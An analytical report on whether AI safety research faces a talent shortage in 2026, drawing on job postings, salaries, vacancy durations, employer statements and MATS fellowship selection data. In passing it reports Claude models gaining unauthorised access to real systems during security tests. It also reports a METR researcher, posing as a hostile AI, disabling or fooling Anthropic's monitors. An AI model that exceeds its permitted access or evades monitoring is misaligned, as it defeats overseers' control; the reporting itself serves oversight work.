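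These figures are less clear than the word "cliff" suggests. The senior titles include Chief of Staff and Director, so some of the jobs are for generalists, hired for operations, management or communications rather than research. About half of the jobs were marked neither senior nor entry-level. Only 11 of the 69 listed a minimum number of years of experience. The median was four, which still counts as "junior" by the 80,000 Hours definition. Both sources suggest that there are few jobs for people with no experience, but the second is only weak evidence that employers mostly want veterans.

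A snapshot of open jobs also exaggerates how common slow-to-fill jobs are. Suppose employers advertise ten junior jobs every month, each of which takes a month to fill, and one senior job, which takes ten months. On a typical day, ten junior and ten senior jobs will be open, so half of the open jobs are senior even though only one in eleven new jobs is. If senior safety jobs do take longer to fill, the June snapshot overstates their share of hiring. The 80,000 Hours figures avoid this bias because they count jobs as staff post them.

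AIS Hiring Snapshot looked at Anthropic separately and found nearly the same share of early-career jobs there. Most of Anthropic's openings aren't in safety, though, so the share may reflect how technology companies hire more than it reflects safety research.

### Research jobs at the frontier labs

The 80,000 Hours board shows only the lab jobs that its staff consider promising, whereas the labs' own careers pages mostly list other work. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed these pages for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. In early March 2026, research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both. Its share had grown over the previous year from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI.

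Much of that growth was in technical jobs that help customers put AI to use. Their share rose from 5 to 11 per cent at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 per cent at OpenAI. Some machine-learning engineers could do these jobs, so a lab's sales effort may compete with its safety teams for the same people, though probably less than its product research does.

The 12 and 7 per cent figures cover all research, most of which is presumably meant to make the models more capable. Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety. They report that OpenAI had 21 openings related to its own computer chips, which made up 3 per cent of its listed roles. That implies about 700 listings in all, of which 7 per cent, or about 50, were for research. Only some of those would be safety posts.

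The percentages also don't show that the labs were cutting back on research, because a lab that opens hundreds of sales jobs can have a smaller research share even while hiring more researchers than ever.

Sorting the listings by hand wouldn't entirely solve the problem. In spring 2026 OpenAI listed one safety job under its Safety Systems department and another under Research, so counting either department alone would miss some safety jobs. Searching for "alignment" would also turn up OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Scientist* (2026), a job in "Human Alignment, Consumer Devices" that belongs to the consumer products department.

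### LinkedIn's 91 per cent

LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, told the company's Talent Connect conference in late September 2026 that AI safety jobs had grown by 91 per cent in a year. Newspapers and websites in several countries repeated the figure within days.

LinkedIn's category is much broader than alignment research. *IA cria nova frente de trabalho* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, says the category includes technical, operational and policy work. One of its examples is checking whether a chatbot reveals confidential information or produces inappropriate content. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo describes work ranging from technical research to policy and building safeguards into products.

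Press coverage of AI safety hiring uses the term "AI safety" broadly. *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, lists salaries of up to $285,000 for an Anthropic analyst who enforces rules such as those on child protection, $239,000 for a Google strategist on child and family safety, and $209,000 for a programme manager in a Meta compliance team. All three jobs are closer to product trust and safety than to alignment research.

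The press reports give a percentage but not the number of jobs, so readers can't tell how much of the growth was in research. Suppose there were 1,000 AI safety jobs a year ago, of which 100 were in alignment. If the alignment jobs stayed at 100 while the other 900 grew to 1,810, the total would still rise by 91 per cent.

Growth in this broad category looks fast compared with AI jobs in general. In August 2026 LinkedIn reported that AI job postings in the United States had roughly doubled since 2023, or grown by about 26 per cent a year. But other new specialties grew faster than safety. Jobs for people who install AI systems at customers' sites rose by 226 per cent over the same year, and jobs for AI forensic analysts, who investigate incidents, rose by 169 per cent. *LinkedIn CEO says job market is 'frozen'* (Chouhan) reports another LinkedIn figure, a 68 per cent annual rise in entry-level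 hiring of AI engineers in the United States. That figure counts people hired, while the 91 per cent counts openings, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

The 80,000 Hours board shows much slower growth than LinkedIn, but the figures don't conflict because they count different jobs over different periods. The available figures for the board end in March 2026, while LinkedIn's year runs to about September.

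### Pay as a test of scarcity

A rise in vacancies alone doesn't show that researchers are scarce, since employers may fill them all. Blank and Stigler's test for a shortage was whether pay was rising relative to pay for comparable work. For AI safety, the comparable work is research on making AI models more capable.

Several employers publish salary ranges. METR's *Member of Technical Staff*, posted in March 2026, is for researchers and engineers who build and run tests of AI models. OpenAI advertised for safety researchers that spring in *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* reports that OpenAI was also hiring for the team that prepares for severe risks from its models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026) is a capabilities research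 job in the later stage of training that makes models better at carrying out tasks on their own. Segye Ilbo quotes two more safety posts that were open around the start of October 2026.

| Job | Date | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| METR, technical staff | March 2026 | $285,548 to $503,116 |
| OpenAI, agent post-training (capabilities) | April 2026 | $295,000 to $445,000 |
| OpenAI, misalignment research | April 2026 | $295,000 to $445,000 |
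| OpenAI, alignment oversight | May 2026 | $250,000 to $445,000 |
| OpenAI, preparedness, from IBTimes UK | May 2026 | $295,000 to $445,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment research, from Segye Ilbo | October 2026 | $350,000 to $500,000 |
| OpenAI, frontier risk mitigation, from Segye Ilbo | October 2026 | $380,000 to $500,000 |

These are very high salaries. LinkedIn puts typical advertised pay at about $177,000 for an AI job in the United States and $80,000 for other jobs. But a high salary isn't evidence of a shortage, since surgeons earn a lot even where every hospital has enough of them. The test depends on how pay has changed.

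OpenAI advertised a job under the same title, *Data Scientist, Safety Systems*, in September 2024 and October 2025, which provides the closest thing to a repeated measurement of pay. The advertised range rose from $245,000 to $385,000 in the first posting to $255,000 to $405,000 in the second, an increase of 4 per cent at the bottom and 5 per cent at the top. Increases this small do not suggest that OpenAI was desperate for staff.

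In May 2026, a similar job, OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety* (2026), had a lower range of $230,000 to $325,000. It covers several teams, including some that deal with fraud and abuse, and therefore probably a wider range of people, so the lower range is not evidence of a pay cut.

OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Alignment* offered $295,000 to $440,000 in December 2025. The following spring, the top of the range for comparable posts was almost unchanged at $445,000, but the bottom fell to $250,000 for alignment oversight and for *Researcher, Alignment Training* (2026). OpenAI may have been opening these jobs to less experienced people, as employers often do when they can't find enough experienced ones, or it may equally have wanted junior researchers all along.

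Pay at OpenAI varies enough between safety jobs that comparing different titles reveals little about the trend. The $500,000 maximum for the risk mitigation job in October 2026 is 12 per cent above the spring figure, but a year earlier OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (2025) already had a range of $310,000 to $460,000. One-off senior posts are even less useful for judging the trend. OpenAI offered a base salary of $555,000 for one such post, Head of Preparedness, in December 2025, a figure that Tech Jack Solutions repeats from the listing.

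### Safety pay and AI pay in general

OpenAI advertised the same salary range for a capabilities job in agent post-training, posted on 24 April 2026, and a safety job on misalignment, posted five days later. OpenAI says the misalignment researcher will build demonstrations of how AI systems can go wrong.

This may just mean that OpenAI has one pay scale for researchers, in which case a scarcity of safety researchers wouldn't appear in the advertised range. OpenAI could respond by leaving safety posts open for longer, accepting weaker candidates or offering more shares. Arrow's point about linked markets also applies, since many of these researchers could do either job.

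A single pair of listings also can't show whether relative pay has changed. If OpenAI paid safety researchers less than capabilities researchers in 2023 and the same in 2026, safety pay rose faster, which would be some evidence of growing scarcity. Equal pay throughout would provide no such evidence. Checking this would take several years of salary ranges for both kinds of work at the same lab and level of seniority.

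In *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security*, the data vendor Thinknum compared the average salary in OpenAI's open listings by team and concluded that the company pays a premium for security and safety roles. But the comparison mixes occupations, and a team that mostly hires researchers and security engineers will have a higher average than one that hires recruiters or account managers. The jobs from April 2026 are a better guide, even though there are only two of them.

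Advertised salaries also leave out shares, which can be a large part of what a lab pays. OpenAI offers equity on top of its salary ranges, and IBTimes UK reports that investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026. Zero G Talent, a recruiter's site and so not a disinterested source, puts total pay for senior safety researchers at the top labs at $500,000 to more than $1 million, including equity. Labs could therefore compete harder for safety researchers by giving them more shares, without changing the advertised salary ranges.

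METR is a nonprofit with no shares to give, so it has to make its whole offer in cash. This helps explain why the top of its pay range is 13 per cent above the $445,000 that OpenAI was offering that spring. METR could match a frontier lab's salary and still lose candidates who expect the lab's shares to be worth more.

Pay for newcomers is much lower. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic pays its safety fellows $3,850 a week. Over a full year that would be about $200,000, or 57 per cent of the minimum in Anthropic's alignment advertisement. Labs evidently value experienced researchers far more than promising beginners. The gap doesn't show that experienced safety researchers are unusually scarce, though, because programmers and doctors also earn more with experience.

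The available salaries can't distinguish a shortage of safety researchers from general competition for people who understand modern AI. OpenAI's advertised base pay shows no sign that employers are bidding up safety salaries well beyond those of other researchers, which counts against one simple version of the shortage claim. However, one company's ranges are weak evidence of what Anthropic or the nonprofits pay.

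### How long posts stay open

How long jobs stay unfilled might indicate a shortage, even if pay can't. No employer seems to publish this, but dated copies of some listings show the minimum time those jobs were open.

OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* job involves testing for unsafe behaviour while a model is still in training. OpenAI posted it on 31 October 2025, and it was still on the company's website 229 days later, on 17 June 2026. *Data Scientist, Safety*, posted on 17 May 2026, was still up on 5 September, 111 days later, and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* was still up after 43 days. The alignment training job may have come down sooner. OpenAI posted it on 7 May, and by 12 June its web address led only to the company's general list of 785 openings. OpenAI could have hired someone, given up or moved the page.

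Xue and Larson reported defence positions open for 90 days or more as evidence of a gap, and two of these OpenAI listings had been up for longer than that. But each defence position was a single funded job. A lab may keep one listing up while it hires several people, so a listing open for seven months could have produced no hires or a dozen.

METR's listing is clearly of this kind. It was up for at least 94 days, from 10 March to 12 June 2026, and says that METR is merging all applications for its researcher roles into one post. People who had applied to be research engineers, research scientists or research stream leads didn't need to apply again. METR was hiring mainly for the team that runs its evaluations, and its work on measuring what models can do was paused at the time. Someone counting vacancies would find one, though METR might have been willing to hire five people or twenty.

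If OpenAI's capabilities postings also stay up for seven months, a long wait to hire a safety researcher isn't evidence of a shortage specific to safety. A fair test would compare safety and capabilities postings from the same month to see which are taken down first, and would preferably include the number of people hired through each.

### Postings and hires

Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. Employers also sometimes advertise the same job several times. The 3,654 postings on the 80,000 Hours board probably include some repeats and a few general invitations to express interest, and nobody knows how many people got jobs through them.

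An employer can post many more research jobs than it has researchers. The UK AI Security Institute placed 117 postings with the research tag in the three years to March 2026, while McAleese estimated that it had 50 full-time equivalent technical researchers in September 2025. It may have struggled to fill many of the posts, but it may also have advertised some of them more than once, hired people who have since left, or recruited social scientists and policy researchers, whose jobs also carry the research tag.

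The same gap exists across the field. McAleese's two counts imply that the number of technical researchers grew by about 320 to 340 between 2022 and 2025. Over a similar period, the board carried 1,157 research postings without the policy tag, about three and a half times as many. But the postings came from several hundred employers, while McAleese listed 113 organisations, including non-technical ones. Some of the people hired replaced others who had left, and some took stepping-stone jobs that he wouldn't count as safety research. The gap therefore doesn't show that more than two-thirds of the jobs stayed empty.

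Both sides of this comparison leave out vacancies that employers never advertise. A director who wants an experienced researcher and knows the four people who could do the job may write to them privately instead of advertising it. If all four decline, the job stays unfilled without appearing on any job board.

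## What labs, evaluators and government institutes say about hiring

Employers know about vacancies they never advertise, and some discuss hiring publicly. In 2026, the clearest complaints of a shortage came from outside the frontier labs: METR, the UK AI Security Institute and, on behalf of safety employers in general, 80,000 Hours. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly said that they were recruiting for safety work or moving their own staff into it, which is different from saying that qualified alignment researchers are hard to find.

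### What the frontier labs say

An employer who says "We are hiring" is saying only that a post exists. One who says "We can't find people" has looked and failed, as would happen in a shortage at the going wage. If a safety lead says "I know whom I'd hire, but I have no approved posts", the limit is the lab's budget or priorities. Training more researchers would help the employer who can't find people, but not the safety lead who has no approved posts.

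OpenAI advertised a job on its preparedness team in May 2026. According to IBTimes UK, the work includes defending models against data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from), building tools to interpret AI reasoning, and tracking how much of OpenAI's own engineering and research AI systems already do. OpenAI wrote that it was "especially important that people in this role are tasteful and strategic". That sounds like research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones without guidance. People with that ability may well be rare, but the advertisement doesn't show that OpenAI failed to find any.

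None of this shows that labs find hiring easy. A safety lead at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI may have complained about it in an interview or podcast, and labs have commercial reasons to keep quiet about posts they can't fill. A lab that admitted to empty safety posts would invite questions about why it was still releasing models. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it posted the preparedness job, and IBTimes UK says investors and regulators were looking closely at how labs manage risk. Anthropic was also preparing for a possible share sale, and Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) describes safety as one of the things that set the company apart from its competitors.

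A lab might also have a reason to exaggerate a shortage, since a lack of candidates is a more comfortable explanation for a small safety team than unwillingness to pay for more staff. But when Olson put Glass.ai's low estimates of their safety staff to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, they said the estimates were too low instead of citing a shortage. They apparently prefer to be thought well staffed, so their silence about hiring problems is hard to interpret.

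### Moving staff inside a lab

A lab can also do more safety work by reassigning staff instead of hiring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. As part of its response, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes their new work as primarily security and the engineers as seconded, so some may return to their old jobs.

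This was a large move. Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer, so 150 people would be 6.5 per cent of its staff. That is also more than the 119 people Glass.ai had identified a few months earlier as Anthropic's entire safety staff.

Anthropic's August move of engineers into security work is weak evidence about the supply of alignment researchers, though. Product engineers write and maintain the software that customers use, and much security work needs similar skills, such as finding flaws in code and limiting who can reach a system. Designing an experiment to find out whether a model conceals its aims is a different skill, so a lab could move 150 engineers in a week while three alignment posts stayed empty. The move does suggest that Anthropic already employed plenty of people who could do security work and had been using them for something else.

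A second move, in November, is more relevant to alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train the models and run them for users. Anthropic was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders. If nobody moved twice, the company reassigned more than 250 people between August and November.

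Some of the alignment work that Mathur describes suits these people well. Anthropic wanted to improve its training data and practice tasks so that its models behave better, and to check whether new training methods make a model's behaviour harder to monitor. An engineer who has spent two years building practice tasks for a commercial model may be better at this than someone who has just finished a safety fellowship. The number of people doing this kind of work seems to depend at least as much on what the lab's management decides as on how many alignment researchers are looking for jobs.

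But Amodei didn't break down the 100 by type of work, so 10 or 60 may have gone to alignment. The delay may also have freed some of the training staff for only a few weeks, so they could return to their teams in January. And people who move into alignment still need someone to choose the research questions, so a lab could have all the engineers it wants and still be short of research leaders. For example, if a team of 10 experienced researchers receives 20 good engineers, it may finish its planned experiments much faster without producing better ideas for the next ones.

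### METR's claim that it lacks people and not money

Beth Barnes, who founded METR in 2022 after working at OpenAI, made the most explicit claim of a shortage. In the summer of 2026 she told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but that the supply of talent held it back. The Chinese financial site 金融界 relays her remarks at length in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had about 35 staff, and Barnes said it would ideally be many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the lack of people already limited how many questions the team could study, and that he would be very happy if the field had ten times as much talent.

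Parikh was talking about a need for ten times as many researchers, and didn't claim that METR or anyone else had openings for that many. Barnes, however, described METR itself as talent-constrained.

METR's finances support her. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still appealing for donations and estimated that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. Even if all 35 employees earned $503,116, the top of METR's advertised range, their salaries would total $17.6 million a year, and $71 million would cover them for four years. METR has other costs, but it accepts free computing power from the labs, though not their money.

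METR gave a more positive account of its recruitment a few weeks before the Business Insider interview. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors helped METR hire excellent researchers, some from top PhD programmes. METR also hired an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit, and gave full-time jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors.

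Both accounts can be true, because an organisation can hire several excellent people in four months and still be unable to become many times larger. Some of the hires were also contractors already working for METR, so they added less new labour than outside hires would have. McAleese estimated that METR had 31 full-time equivalent technical staff in September 2025. If that was about right, METR had grown slowly at best by the following summer, when it had 35 employees, including operations and policy staff.

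The difference in tone also suits the two audiences. Donors reading a progress report want to know that their money has paid for staff, while readers of a news story about a shortage may include potential applicants. But Barnes's statement works against METR's interests in one respect, because a charity that says money isn't its problem gives donors a reason to fund other organizations instead. That makes the statement somewhat more believable than an employer's usual complaint about recruitment.

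### Scarce at what pay?

On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, so low pay by ordinary standards doesn't seem to be why it is short of people. But it has no shares to offer, a point its president, Chris Painter, raised in the Business Insider interview. As 金融界 relays it, he thought more lab employees might be willing to join for about the same salary but no shares if there were a clear system of regulation. He also thought that either regulation or agreed industry standards would let the field expand very quickly.

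If Painter is right, many of the people METR wants already work at frontier labs and could do the job, but are unwilling to take it on present terms. A larger cash offer might persuade some of them. Others might care more about whether an outside evaluator has any power over the labs, which is presumably why Painter thinks regulation would help. More than 1,300 lab employees signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it. This suggests that quite a few lab staff share METR's worries, but it is weak evidence of how many would move, because signing a letter is much easier than giving up shares.

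METR's selection process could also slow its growth. Candidates may have to pass a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial that typically lasts about two days. METR pays candidates for the work tests and trials, which limits the burden on them. The main burden on METR is its researchers' time. If it invited 30 people to a trial and each needed one researcher's attention for the two days, the trials would take 60 working days, about a quarter of one researcher's year, not including time spent training recruits. With $71 million, METR can afford this, but its researchers would have less time to evaluate models.

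Demand for evaluators may also rise soon, since testing one company's system can take a skilled person weeks. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, required access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For it, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile AI system might, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

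Mathur reports that Amodei has proposed laws under which government agencies or licensed outside organisations would have to test frontier models, and labs would host independent evaluators with access like an employee's. If five labs each took three such evaluators, they would need 15 people, equivalent to more than two-fifths of METR's staff. A new law could create that demand much faster than anyone could train the evaluators, which would probably cause a dynamic shortage.

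Regulation could therefore ease METR's hiring problem or make it worse. It would give lab staff a reason to move to outside evaluators, as Painter hopes, but those evaluators would also have many more posts to fill.

### Hiring at the UK institute

A September 2026 recruiting post for the UK AI Security Institute described hiring as the institute's bottleneck. This supports METR's account, but less strongly than it first appears, because employers can attract applicants by stressing how badly they need them.

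A hiring "bottleneck" can also mean either that too few people can do the work or that it takes too long to approve a post, interview candidates and check their backgrounds. Government bodies often have the second problem. If the institute found a suitable researcher in March, made an offer in July and lost her to a lab that had decided in three weeks, hiring would be the bottleneck even though the country wasn't short of suitable researchers. The institute's 215 postings on the 80,000 Hours board in three years show that it tried to recruit on a large scale, but not which of these problems it had.

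### Whether safety organisations draw on the same people

If METR and the UK institute fill their posts with people who already do safety work elsewhere, each hire leaves a vacancy at another organisation. Replying to critics online, Barnes disputed the suggestion that METR had used up much of the safety community's experienced technical talent. She said that only two or three of its current employees had worked full time on technical AI safety before they joined. She also said she keeps track of this when hiring because she doesn't want to pull people away from other good work.

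A critic replied that about half the names on METR's staff page belonged to people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years, and listed 14 of them, including Barnes, who had been an alignment researcher at OpenAI in 2019. Barnes went through the list and said that several people had done safety work only as students or summer fellows, and that one had come to METR straight from an undergraduate degree. Others had worked in grantmaking or operations, which she hadn't counted as technical. She also named someone the critic had missed, whom she considered the clearest example.

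Of these 15 people, about three count under Barnes's strict definition, or perhaps six with the cases she thought debatable or wasn't sure about. All 15 count under the critic's definition. Barnes conceded that her first wording was an overstatement and narrowed it. She and the critic mostly agreed about what the 15 had done before, but disagreed about whether hiring a former summer fellow takes anything away from the rest of the field.

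It does if the fellow would otherwise have joined another safety organisation, as the critic thought most of the people on the list would have. It doesn't if the fellow would have gone into ordinary software work, or if METR trained someone interested in safety to do the work well. A list of previous jobs can't settle this, because it doesn't show what the fellows would otherwise have done.

METR's difficulty with recruitment may also be partly self-imposed, because of Barnes's rule about hiring. An evaluator wants people who can already run a research project, and many of them work at frontier labs or other safety organisations. METR can't match the shares that labs offer, and Barnes is reluctant to hire from other safety organisations. That leaves new PhDs, and engineers and scientists from outside AI safety, which fits METR's account of whom it hired in the spring.

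Barnes contrasted METR with Anthropic, where she could name from memory 30 people who had spent years on technical safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities or nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about two or so, and thought there were probably about 30 more whose cases were less clear. Thirty people would be three-quarters of the 40 technical safety staff McAleese counted at Anthropic, although some of the 30 may have moved to other work there. Another participant in the discussion agreed that METR had not significantly harmed the supply of people for technical safety work, but thought that Anthropic had harmed it a great deal. The participant thought Google DeepMind had harmed it moderately, partly offset because many people prefer to live in London.

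"Harm" here means that other employers have fewer people to hire. Most of the 30 presumably kept doing safety research at Anthropic, with more computing power and access to better models than a nonprofit could give them. Their moves were good for safety if researchers achieve more inside a lab than outside it. Headcounts and vacancies don't measure this, but it matters a great deal to METR, because an evaluator who works at Anthropic can't assess the company independently.

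Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist of the UK institute, appealed in July 2026 for people to take leadership posts outside the labs. Moving a leader from a lab to a nonprofit doesn't add a researcher to the field, but it could raise the number the field can employ. Suppose a lab's alignment team has eight people able to supervise others and a nonprofit has one. If one of the eight moves, the lab loses an eighth of its supervisory capacity and the nonprofit doubles its own. The nonprofit could then hire perhaps four more juniors from the applicants it now rejects. If nonprofits lack leaders, that shortage can cause both many unplaced applicants and long-standing vacancies.

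Some people in the discussion with Barnes doubted that technical researchers were the scarcest group. One thought technical safety work was among the less valuable kinds for an extra person to do, and that people with general, entrepreneurial or communications skills were much more valuable. This is a judgement about need, and someone who accepts it could agree with Barnes that the field is short of people without wanting more alignment researchers.

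### An appeal to change careers

Late in 2026, 80,000 Hours used its podcast to make the case for a shortage to a much wider audience. In *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, Rodriguez says that many safety organisations can't grow as fast as they need to because they "can't find the right people", and that substantial funding is available for good projects. She says she would once have answered "Yeah, maybe" to someone who asked whether to switch, but she now asks people who could work on AI safety to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

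Rodriguez sees the need as urgent because she believes AI companies could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, with models that are smarter than people in every way and that nobody can control. If she is right, almost any number of people working on the problem today is too small. A listener who expects the same developments to take 20 years could agree with her about vacancies and still see no reason to leave a job in global health this winter.

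The appeal's own timetable means it makes most sense for people who already have a skill that safety organisations can use at once. Rodriguez borrows a calculation from Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on projects for a scenario in which little time is left. If only a year remains and switching takes three months, a newcomer has nine useful months, and waiting one more month loses a ninth of them, about 11 per cent. But if the field is short of experienced researchers, three months is too little time to train one. By the same calculation, somebody who needs two years of training to lead a project would have no useful months.

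Most of the work she recommends isn't alignment research. Zabel's priorities are influencing AI companies, influencing policy that can move quickly, and safety research that can produce useful results soon. Rodriguez suggests testing models at METR, the UK institute or Apollo Research, another evaluator, but she also suggests working on state laws, joining government offices and telling the public what AI companies are doing. As an example of someone the organisation's AI careers adviser has helped, Rodriguez cites a woman with about 15 years' experience running operations at an education company. That experience would be of little use to an alignment team filling a research post, but it might be very welcome at a nonprofit that needs an operations manager.

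80,000 Hours exists to move people into this kind of work, so it has an interest in telling them they are needed. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving, one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders, also funds some of the groups she recommends. Those groups benefit from more applications, even if they turn most applicants down.

She warns that people may apply and hear nothing back, and expects that she would struggle with the rejections herself. Employers want people who already understand the field and can do good work without much direction, which is hard for someone changing careers. Her colleagues who advise career changers find that people reasonably often give up once they see how much work the switch takes. A recruiter has little to gain from saying any of this, so her warnings deserve at least as much weight as her claim about vacancies.

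## Applications, selection and placement in research fellowships

Rodriguez's warning about rejection applies most to research fellowships, the usual way into technical safety work for people without experience. MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7 per cent.

### One intake in detail

MATS (2026) studied how it had chosen these fellows, and those of earlier cohorts, in 31 short analyses. One of them, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, gives the numbers:

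| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants to MATS first described their background and motivation, and chose research tracks such as theory, policy or empirical work (experiments on AI models). A language model removed the applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest. Mentors saw applicants only after this screening. MATS mentors work in "streams", each with its own research agenda. Applicants chose which streams to apply to, and the mentors in each stream reviewed those applicants and ranked the ones they wanted.

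The scoring stage removed 1,187 people, more than any other stage. On the empirical track, research skill made up half of the score, technical skill 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS multiplied the research part by 0.85 for applicants with experience in an adjacent field and by 0.6 for those from a distant one. An applicant who earned 3 out of 4 on all three parts would score 3 with directly relevant experience and 2.4 with experience in a distant field. The second score is slightly below 2.44, the average among first-time applicants who reached the empirical streams.

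The 63 people on the waiting list are more relevant to the question of a shortage than the 2,077 who got no offer. At least one stream had ranked each of the 63, but MATS did not offer them a place. There were half as many people on the waiting list as offers. The true number of suitable people is probably higher, because a stream with room for two fellows has little reason to rank twenty. The 519 who reached a test, interview or ranking are a more generous estimate, though the language model had already removed some people whom mentors might have liked.

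### What the selection predicts

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares applicants' scores with the mentors' choices. It uses AUC, which here is the chance that a random applicant on at least one stream's list had a higher score than a random applicant on none. Random scores would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.82 across all 1,683 empirical applicants, but this figure is inflated because the streams never saw most of the low scorers. Among applicants who reached the streams, it was 0.68.

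Some low scorers still reached the streams, apparently as exceptions or through another track. Streams ranked between 5 and 10 per cent of the people they saw from the bottom three-fifths of scores, compared with 29 per cent from the top fifth. The score clearly helps predict whom streams will rank, but the language model probably removed some people whom a stream would have wanted.

A selection process can agree with mentors without picking good researchers. The summer 2026 fellows hadn't yet done any work that MATS could assess, so MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses mentors' ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts. All the information MATS had recorded from the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in those ratings. MATS summarises this as less than 25 per cent, which is true of only one cohort. However, the higher figures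 probably overstate how well applications predict ratings, because with at least seven predictors and about sixty fellows per cohort, even random data would explain around 12 per cent of the variation.

MATS found that its coding test predicted who got in (AUC 0.70 to 0.78) but not how mentors later rated them. Test scores had correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 with mentor ratings (*C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*). MATS considers this strong evidence for dropping the test or giving it less weight.

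That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ratings cover only people whom MATS admitted. If a programme admits anyone who is excellent at either coding or research, the fellows with poor coding test scores will be excellent researchers. Among fellows, test scores may then appear unrelated to ratings, or even negatively related. Applicants who were bad at both could have done much worse than any fellow, but they have no ratings because the programme rejected them.

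An applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor. In MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, it helped to predict both mentors' ratings and whether fellows published afterwards. Selecting on it favours people who have already had a chance to do research.

If MATS can predict performance only roughly, it must be rejecting some people who would have done as well as some of those it admits. The results for repeat applicants hint at this. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 567 people in the summer 2026 intake who had applied before, about a quarter of the total. Streams ranked 15.2 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants.

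MATS attributes most of this gap to the earlier stages. But among empirical applicants who reached the streams, the rates still differed, at 25.9 and 14.6 per cent, although the two groups had nearly the same average score. Some of the returning applicants had presumably improved, and weaker ones may not have tried again. Either way, MATS turned down some people whom its mentors wanted in a later round.

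### Falling acceptance rates and surplus mentors

MATS reports that it admitted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. The 2025 figure counts everyone who submitted the first form. Among applicants who completed every stage, the rate was about 7 per cent.

This difference can also make the number of applicants appear to have grown when it hasn't. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025 and 2,210 for summer 2026, before removing duplicates. The 2026 figure seems to include everyone who submitted the first form. For summer 2025, MATS's 98 fellows and 4.3 per cent acceptance rate imply that about 2,300 people submitted that form, so the number of applicants may not have grown. On this basis, the acceptance rate rose from 4.3 to 5.7 per cent,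 making MATS slightly easier to get into.

In the same analysis, the share of applicants with doctorates falls from 28 per cent in the cohort before summer 2026 to 8 per cent in the summer 2026 cohort. Missing answers may explain much of this drop, since the education levels for summer 2026 add up to only 75 per cent, so it may not mean that far fewer experienced people were applying.

People in the field disagree about whether tougher competition has produced better fellows. Ahead of the winter 2026 programme, a critic said that the typical fellow had got worse with each recent cohort, and that by the end of the programme half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone at MATS replied that placements, coding scores and mentors' ratings had all consistently risen, and that many mentors now mainly want people who can run experiments.

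MATS's later analysis gives little support to either side. Mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, and the share of fellows with high ratings stayed between 25 and 35 per cent. Fellows' quality could still have changed, because the mentors also changed and may rate fellows against one another rather than against those of two years earlier.

MATS also turns away mentors. It accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent for winter 2026. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have about 80 places.

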